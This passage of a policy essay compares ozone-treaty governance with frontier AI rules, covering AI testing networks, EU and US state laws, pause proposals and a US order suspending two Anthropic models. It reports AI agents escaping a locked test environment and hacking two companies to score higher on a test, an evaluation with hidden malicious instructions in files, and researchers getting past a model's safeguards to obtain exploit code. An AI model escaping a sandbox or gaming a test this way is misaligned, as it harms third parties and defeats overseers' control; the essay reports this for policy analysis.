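A rule also needs measurements. Under the ozone treaty, the Parties can compare each other's annual consumption with their limits. For AI, the best candidate to supply such measurements is the network of government testing bodies that Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in November 2024.

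In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Britain became its coordinator. The network's remit also changed, and members now concentrate on how to test AI well and leave others to decide what results would be unacceptable.

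This narrower remit has produced results. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which the members agree. Testers should say what an evaluation is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting the best performance from a model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will focus particularly on AI agents.

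The members have also tested models together in three published exercises. In the third, nine of the ten members, all except the United States, studied AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on cyberattacks, led by Britain, and another on fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore. The Singapore strand used simulated tools and 158 tasks, divided equally between fraud and leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read.

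The testers gave the tasks to two models, and had people and two other models judge whether each response was safe. They calculated a pass rate, which is the share of tasks the human judges considered safe, and a discrepancy rate, which is how often the human and model judges disagreed. The discrepancy rate matters to anyone writing a threshold. Suppose a rule required agents to behave safely in 80 of 100 tasks. If human judges passed 85 and a judging model passed 75, the same agent would meet the threshold when judged by people and miss it when judged by the model.

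The exercise was meant to expose such problems. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, and said that test results and model capabilities were not their primary focus. That was sensible for a young science, but it means no government could use the results to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous. Fraud and leaked passwords are also far less severe than the weapons and loss of control that ministers described in Seoul, though the cyberattack strand comes closer.

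Better tests will not be enough, because a score also has to correspond to some danger in the world. In February 2026 the members had not agreed whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm. Anthropic also had difficulty connecting scores to danger in its own tests of biological knowledge.

Another obstacle is that testers would need access to each new model before its release, but developers do not grant this access to the network as a whole. Brookings reports that the American institute has its own agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute may therefore already have the most useful measurements, but it is the one member that did not join the third exercise.

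The other members are not equally able to check results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any model. A country in that position can help design a test but still has to trust others for the result. If the results ever determined whether a company could release a model, more governments would want to repeat the tests themselves.

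The network could supply the methods, and perhaps eventually the measurements, needed for shared thresholds, but its members have no mandate to set them.

### Whether shared facts have to come first

A defender of these arrangements would say that their neutrality makes them possible. China nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and might not have done so if the report had included draft rules for Chinese companies. The UN panel includes two scientists from China and two from the United States. Rival governments that disagree about much else can still discuss whether a model helps someone write malware, and they may find it easier to negotiate once they accept the same facts.

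Environmental history partly supports this. European governments monitored acid rain together before they agreed to cut emissions, and governments planned joint research on the ozone layer ten years before the Montreal Protocol. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the two reports were already helping international forums converge on a common set of AI risks.

But the United States stopped backing the Safety Report even though the report stayed neutral, making no recommendations in 2025 or 2026. China is still outside the network of institutes, although the network's work is just as technical. Governments can see even measurement as a contest between countries. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, says one aim of the institute's work is to "counter authoritarian influence".

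The ozone treaty also shows that governments can set rules before all the facts are known. Its regular assessments began only after governments had set the first limits, and they were useful because there was already a schedule to revise. If governments wait for the AI reports to settle the science before setting rules, they may wait indefinitely, since the reports warn that the evidence will keep arriving late.

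By September 2026, twenty countries and the EU had asked the UN for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance, but neither the United States nor China had joined the request (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). Two days after that report, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reported that Kratsios, speaking at the Security Council, had repeated the US government's rejection of global AI rules. The United States and China had meanwhile opened their own talks on AI safety. A shared account of the risks could help those talks, but American scientists had already helped write one, and it had not changed Washington's view of global rules.

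## How voluntary promises have become legal duties

While governments at the UN disagreed about global rules, the European Union and three American states were turning parts of the companies' safety frameworks into law. Regulators there can now fine a company for breaking certain promises, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. Each law's requirements determine whether it also stops a company from promising less in future.

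### Where the laws came from

The best evidence that company frameworks influenced legislation is the text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. They therefore concluded that reporting had to become mandatory.

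The influence of the Seoul commitments is harder to show. The findings do not mention them, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, names three other inspirations: the EU's AI Act, a report by experts Newsom convened, and SB 1047, a stricter bill that he vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit, so Californian lawmakers did not get the idea of mandatory safety protocols from Seoul. But the Seoul commitments probably made the law easier to defend, because lawmakers would have found it harder to speak of an industry best practice without the frameworks that companies published around the Seoul deadline.

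The committee also cites the International AI Safety Report for its risk categories and its account of the evidence dilemma, so the report did reach California lawmakers.

Copying between the states is much easier to trace. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the two laws use the same language on frameworks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled in significant part on both. A separate bill published by the Illinois General Assembly repeats,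 almost word for word, California's finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

European governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies accepted the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have shaped it. Williams and Freund still count the Act among the laws that built on company frameworks, because a later Code of Practice makes its general duties concrete. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its central safety document, a "Safety and Security Framework", has thresholds and planned safeguards much like those companies were already writing.

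### What companies must do

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", which by default are those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, its framework and a report on each new model. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them.

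The Code requires companies to publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the Code but had published no framework by June 2026. If its models fall into the systemic-risk class, it may have a framework that only the regulator has seen.

The three American laws use a higher computing threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, such a developer must publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of models inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false or misleading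 statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, if that model was above the law's computing threshold. A large developer must now publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of how far outsiders took part in them, by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, so calling a public release a "preview" would not have given Google more time. A company also cannot avoid the requirement by deciding for itself that a model is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The law instead uses the amount of computing power used to train the model, though the public may still not know that amount.

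New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must first file a statement naming their owners and a contact for the state, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

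Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they comply with the framework requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These audits are close to the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed, which only two companies had promised voluntarily.

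| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | By default, over 10²⁵ training operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly compliance audit | No, but the Code calls for outside testing of models, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
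| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Scheduled review | Report on the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Yearly advice on definitions, from January 2027 | Report with any recommended changes, from January 2028 | Yearly report with recommended changes, from January 2029 |

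All three states also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of revenue. Downs argued that deterring a more profitable violation takes a larger penalty. A $1 million fine might persuade a company to file a report on time, but would hardly make it hold back a model worth billions. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more than the fine.

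### Promising less

A duty to have a safety framework can leave the standard of safety to the developer. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and then to do what they wrote, but the Californian committee stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

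California's SB 53 also leaves out the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to pause if safeguards are inadequate. It does turn the promise to publish a framework into law, and it requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model unless its filters block 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The filters on its newest model block only 80 per cent.

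If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue. But it could lawfully release the model if it first lowered the figure in the framework to 75 per cent. It would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody would have to accept it. The public might therefore not see the revised framework until after the release, although the report due at deployment must summarise how the company followed its framework. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline than the law, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

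An Illinois auditor would then check the company against the 75 per cent figure. The audit makes a promise harder to ignore, but the company can still weaken the promise if it gives a justification, which Illinois, like California, requires for any material change.

The company must still keep a framework that covers every required subject, report incidents and follow its remaining rules. It also cannot describe the weaker filter as equally safe if it knows otherwise. But California sets no numerical minimum for how strong the filter must be.

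European law comes closer to a real standard. Signatories of the Code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for this, but the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on those criteria, so a company cannot lower the standard by editing its framework. The Commission could argue that 75 per cent was too low, even if the company's framework allowed it, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The standard is vague, so a regulator would need strong evidence and some determination to enforce it.

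In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause. Williams and Freund mention that the company had recently published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. If that document is Anthropic's framework under SB 53, California could never have enforced the promise to pause unless Anthropic had repeated it there. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal framework, the result would have been much the same, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons for the change.

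Keeping two documents, a voluntary policy and a legal framework, may let a company set more ambitious public goals because it does not risk a fine for missing them. But regulators may then be unable to enforce the policy that journalists and researchers discuss. The ban on misleading statements partly closes this gap because it covers whatever a company tells people about how it manages catastrophic risk, not only what it says in the legal framework. A company could therefore still face a lawsuit if its voluntary policy claimed a safeguard it had already abandoned.

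The laws support disclosure more firmly. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's new Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what companies must report to California in regular summaries and to the EU under the Code. If Anthropic stopped publishing the reports, it would still have to tell the regulators much of what is in them.

### Whether the laws can tighten

Unlike the summit declarations, all four laws include some form of scheduled review. The reviews differ in what they cover and in who can act on the results.

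California's law has the narrowest provision for updates. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can act on the advice. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust part of the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to satisfy opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

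Illinois revived the idea of audits nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, with a start date two years earlier than the one California had abandoned. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on companies' own reports towards independent verification. New York had already shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and raised the fine for repeat violations. The rules tightened from one state to the next because new legislatures improved on an existing text without waiting for a scheduled review.

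Copying can also weaken a law. Hochul wanted the RAISE Act rewritten because, she argued, it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

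New York's regulators have more freedom than California's because a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law. This resembles an ozone adjustment, except that the requirements named in the Act concern disclosure and don't limit how dangerous a model may be. When Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

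The EU has the most direct route from evidence to action. The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act also created a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. Unlike the UN panel, this one reports to a regulator with the power to respond. But the delegated power is mainly useful for extending existing duties to more models. To add a new duty, such as a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, the EU would have to amend the Act.

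### Delays and attempts to override the states

The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 also postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, according to Brookings. These obligations cover AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education. The delay is backsliding on the Act as a whole, but it does not affect the duties on frontier model developers, which grew out of company frameworks. Those duties are in a different part of the Act and had applied since August 2025. Still, the delay shows that European legislators will reopen the Act when industry finds a deadline difficult, and they could do the same for the frontier model rules.

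The American federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release, but they would break no law by declining. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Brookings notes that the order gives no purpose for the access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while NIST, whose institute tests models, has only a consultative role.

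Washington was still willing to restrict AI companies. Later that month, another Trump order cut foreigners off from the most advanced American models, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). The administration was prepared to compel companies to limit who could access a model, but not to make them meet general safety conditions before releasing one.

A greater threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again trying to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

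Two proposals followed in 2026. One, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the override began in early 2027 and covered Illinois's audits, it would cancel the first two rounds, in 2028 and 2029.

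The Senate draft is harder to classify. It too would override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three state laws gives a state the power to block models. Replacing them with a well-enforced federal law could therefore tighten the rules overall, but overriding them and putting little in their place would be backsliding. In mid-November 2026, New York was still preparing to enforce its law despite both proposals.

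The states have limited means of resisting federal pre-emption. California's law expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. Illinois lets companies follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. That clause protects the audits from a weak federal scheme that leaves state law in place, but not from an act of Congress that overrides state law altogether.

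The state laws are harder to reverse than the summit declarations. Lawmakers would have to repeal them openly, and a governor cannot cancel another state's law. If California, New York or Illinois repealed its law, a company would still face similar duties in the other two. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. However, a single federal law could override all the state laws.

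### The G7's voluntary route

The G7 has tried to make companies' practices comparable without legislation. In 2023, it agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. Companies that take part in the related reporting framework answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and the framework has no fines.

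Officials updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. According to Brookings, the leaders' texts from the summit in Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Updating the framework can improve its questions, but the leaders did nothing to make answering them compulsory.

The French hosts had invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders. Kirton thought the companies and governments shared an interest in a common approach, since firms do not want to meet eight different sets of rules. In a Brookings article, the technology policy expert Tom Wheeler urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer on AI standards, "but make it enforceable". A shared standard would add to the Seoul commitments only if a company could not abandon it as easily as Anthropic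 dropped its promise to pause. Brookings lists a move towards harmonised rules among the leaders' commitments, but those rules concerned child safety.

Kirton is more optimistic about the G7's promises. He reports that members have complied with 74 per cent of the group's commitments on AI and quantum technology, and on average with 91 per cent of the digital commitments they made in 2025. But those promises may have been easy to keep.

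### National law before a treaty

In the ozone case, governments agreed to limits in a treaty and then wrote them into national law. A legislature that later relaxed its limits would put its country in breach of the treaty, and the other Parties could find out from the country's annual data. No treaty requires the AI laws. If California repealed SB 53 or the EU weakened the AI Act, neither would break a promise to another government, because none of the summit texts commits anyone to keep such a law.

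National rules can come first and still lead to an international agreement. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. National rules let governments find out which requirements work, and they give companies that already comply at home a reason to want their foreign competitors to face the same duties.

Lawmakers can also connect their rules without a treaty. One Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, would have let developers meet part of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Such recognition would save companies from writing a new framework for every market, but it would also make Illinois's rules depend partly on EU decisions.

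Even closely connected laws would leave large gaps. Regulators in Europe and the three states have little power over a Chinese developer that offers no models there, and companies that do operate there face computing thresholds, deadlines and fines that vary by jurisdiction. The ozone treaty gave developed countries a common schedule, but no two governments have yet agreed on how dangerous an AI model may be before its developer must hold it back.

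## Why producers accepted stricter ozone controls, and whether AI developers would

The Parties to the ozone treaty could tighten its schedules only because enough of them wanted to. In the 1990s, most governments and some of the companies that made the chemicals supported tighter schedules. Historians disagree about why. The answer matters for AI because a procedure for tightening limits would achieve little if developers and their governments refused to use it.

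### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Scientists could measure the harm CFCs did. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply since the 1970s, and other teams could repeat the measurements. Nobody had yet proved the cause, but Molina and Rowland had proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments also knew that thinner ozone would harm people, chiefly by causing skin cancer.

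Few companies had to change. Five made CFCs in the United States, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In the 1970s DuPont publicly promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. Like an AI company with a pause commitment, it judged the evidence itself, and for more than a decade found it insufficient. It also cut its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

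DuPont supported international limits on CFCs in September 1986, but not a phase-out. Three US senators reminded its chairman of the company's old promise to stop making CFCs if the science justified it, and on 4 March 1988 he told them that it did not. On 15 March an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

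DuPont could afford to accept controls on CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales and were a cheap commodity with thin margins. The likely substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, which favoured large firms with good laboratories. But refrigerator makers had no reason to pay extra for a new coolant while the old one was still on sale, so DuPont needed a legal limit to create the market. American producers also expected their government to regulate them, because an environmental group had sued to force it to. An international agreement would at least put their European competitors under the same rules.

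### Trade limits and a small example

The Protocol also put pressure on governments that stayed out. From 1990, Parties could not import CFCs from non-Parties, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-Party could avoid these bans by showing that it complied with the Protocol's controls.

Scott Barrett, whose experiment on pledges appears earlier, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such limits changed what each state stood to gain. Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that joins the treaty loses 3 by giving up the chemicals, and every state, including the one that joined, gains 1 as a result. Each state also gains 1 from every other state it trades with. All ten trade with one another unless the treaty limits trade, in which case members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders.

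| Other states that have joined | No trade limits: join | No trade limits: stay out | Trade limits: join | Trade limits: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

In the row where six others have joined, a state without trade limits gets 13 by joining (7 in ozone benefits plus 9 from trade, minus the cost of 3) and 15 by staying out (6 in ozone benefits plus 9 from trade). With trade limits, it gets 10 by joining (7 plus 6, minus 3) and 9 by staying out (6 plus 3).

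Without the limits, a state always does better by 2 if it stays out, even though each of the ten would get 16 if all joined and only 9 if none did. With the limits, joining becomes the better choice once six others have joined. With five others in, staying out is still better, but only by 1. With four or fewer, the limits make joining even less attractive than it would be without them, because a state that joins loses more trading partners than it keeps. The first few members therefore need some assurance that others will follow. The Protocol provided it by entering into force only after at least eleven states, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified.

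The actual limits covered a narrow range of goods, so the gains and losses were smaller. Members also gave up some trade, but they had good reason to carry out the threat because the import ban stopped manufacturers from moving production to a country outside the treaty and shipping the CFCs back.

### The Multilateral Fund

Trade limits alone might not have brought in China and India. Both used few CFCs in 1987 but planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, and both declined to join a treaty that would make those refrigerators more expensive. At their 1990 meeting in London, the Parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The US government opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting.

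The Parties set the fund's first three-year budget at $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund, so donors cannot decide alone what to pay for. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. That is cheap for the result, but what the fund paid for was well defined, because engineers could calculate the cost of converting a particular factory.

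### What historians think mattered most

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, gives much of the credit in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) to diplomacy and to governments' willingness to act before substitutes were ready. In his account, companies invested in replacements once the treaty made it certain that CFC sales would fall. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on expert assessments. An authoritative review of the science made inaction hard to defend, and technical panels with many engineers from industry later found alternatives for one use after another. Barrett emphasises incentives, namely the trade limits, the fund, and an unusually good bargain for rich countries. He cites an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and gain it about $1.4 trillion, even if it acted alone.

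Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) attributes DuPont's behaviour to its commercial strategy. Profit probably explains why the company could accept limits in 1986. It explains the company's change of position in March 1988 less well, because the scientific evidence changed in those twenty days while the market for substitutes hardly did. DuPont's change of position and the scientific assessments helped governments to reach agreement, and the fund and trade limits then brought in countries that had stayed away.

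The most useful disagreement for AI is about whether the substitutes or the rules came first. If companies accept limits only once they have something else to sell, governments may have to wait for a technical solution. Benedick's account implies that governments could set a limit first and expect companies to find a solution. The dates mostly support him, since DuPont backed limits before it could sell replacements on a large scale. But DuPont's chemists already knew of promising candidates, and the company had said replacements could be ready in about five years if there was a market.

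### How frontier AI compares

| What helped in the ozone case | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large producers | Present: a handful of leading developers and a concentrated supply of chips |
| A substitute that the same firms could sell | Partial for misuse, missing for loss of control |
| A measured harm with a known cause | Disputed |
| Trade limits that ended when a state joined or complied | Export controls exist, but no country can get them lifted by accepting safety rules |
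| Money for poorer countries to comply | Offers of technology and finance that are not tied to safety |

AI computing power and chipmaking are more concentrated than CFC production was. Brookings, citing the UN panel, reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that this massive infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor. But its concentration also gives inspectors relatively few places to look, although they would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

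**Substitutes.** A model with filters is the closest thing to a safer product that the same firm can sell. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for everyone else. This let the company sell most of the benefit while withholding the most dangerous help with cyberattacks. But the filters also block some harmless requests, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques for getting around safeguards.

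Filters do even less to prevent loss of control. That risk comes from the abilities customers pay for, such as carrying out long tasks and writing software without supervision. A refrigerator cools just as well with another gas, but nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that humans can reliably control. Anthropic and OpenAI also get nearly all their income from AI, while DuPont got very little of its income from CFCs. Google is closer to DuPont's position because it has a large advertising business.

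**Agreement on the harm.** *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping says it must develop under human control. The closest AI equivalent to the Antarctic measurements may be an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The breach rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

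The incident is good evidence that a model can do what ministers in Seoul feared. It does not show how likely a much worse incident is, and outsiders cannot repeat it as they could the ozone measurements. There is no accepted estimate of what would be gained or lost by limiting AI, so a government that doubts the danger can reasonably point to the value of the technology it would be giving up.

Organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. Few of these governments host a frontier developer, so they have little to shut down and would not need compensation. They want access to AI, and a fund that provided computing power or models to countries that adopted agreed safety rules might attract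 them, but nobody has created one.

### What developers said about slowing down together

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause with others. In an essay on 4 June 2026, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. It warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

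Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Four months earlier, the company had given up its promise to pause alone, also on the grounds that others would carry on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds, without further detail, that Anthropic planned to study what a credible pause would need.

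This condition works like the Protocol's rule on entry into force, since nobody has to act until enough others have agreed. But the Protocol specified eleven states and two-thirds of consumption, which anyone could check. "Multiple" labs could mean three or ten, and somebody would have to decide what counts as stopping. For example, a company could halt one large training run and continue improving its existing models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

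Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had set an even stricter condition that January, when he said in an interview at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. That would give any single holdout a veto, which the ozone negotiators avoided. He also committed only himself. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he left the post in August, during a restructuring that followed delays to the company's models.

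OpenAI's position is less clear. It argued for a different approach in a report published the day before Anthropic's essay. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had each argued in writing that governments should regulate frontier AI.

Two weeks later, employees went further than some of their employers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people at the four companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories want to be able to slow down if they need to, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that their statement does not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure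 not to slow down on its own, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the obstacle is as great as people assume. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk all say that AI could be extremely dangerous, and she asks why they can't agree to stop and then bring in the others they need. She has a point, since four people are far easier to assemble than 198 Parties. But an agreement among them would not cover Chinese developers, and American competition law might prevent rivals from jointly withholding products. Their boards and investors could also replace them. They probably need governments to make such a deal last, which is what the 1,200 employees asked for.

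Some observers suspect that Anthropic had commercial motives for calling for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days earlier. A company near the front might gain from a pause that kept others from overtaking it. DuPont's motives were commercial, and its support still helped the negotiators. But DuPont could expect to earn more from the substitutes, while an AI developer would have no new frontier model to sell during a pause.

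### How the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government used powers meant for controlling exports to order the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

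Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. The company later said it had tested eight weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the capability that prompted the order was already widely available. Anthropic, which had a stake in the matter, also reported that the government's own testers had found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

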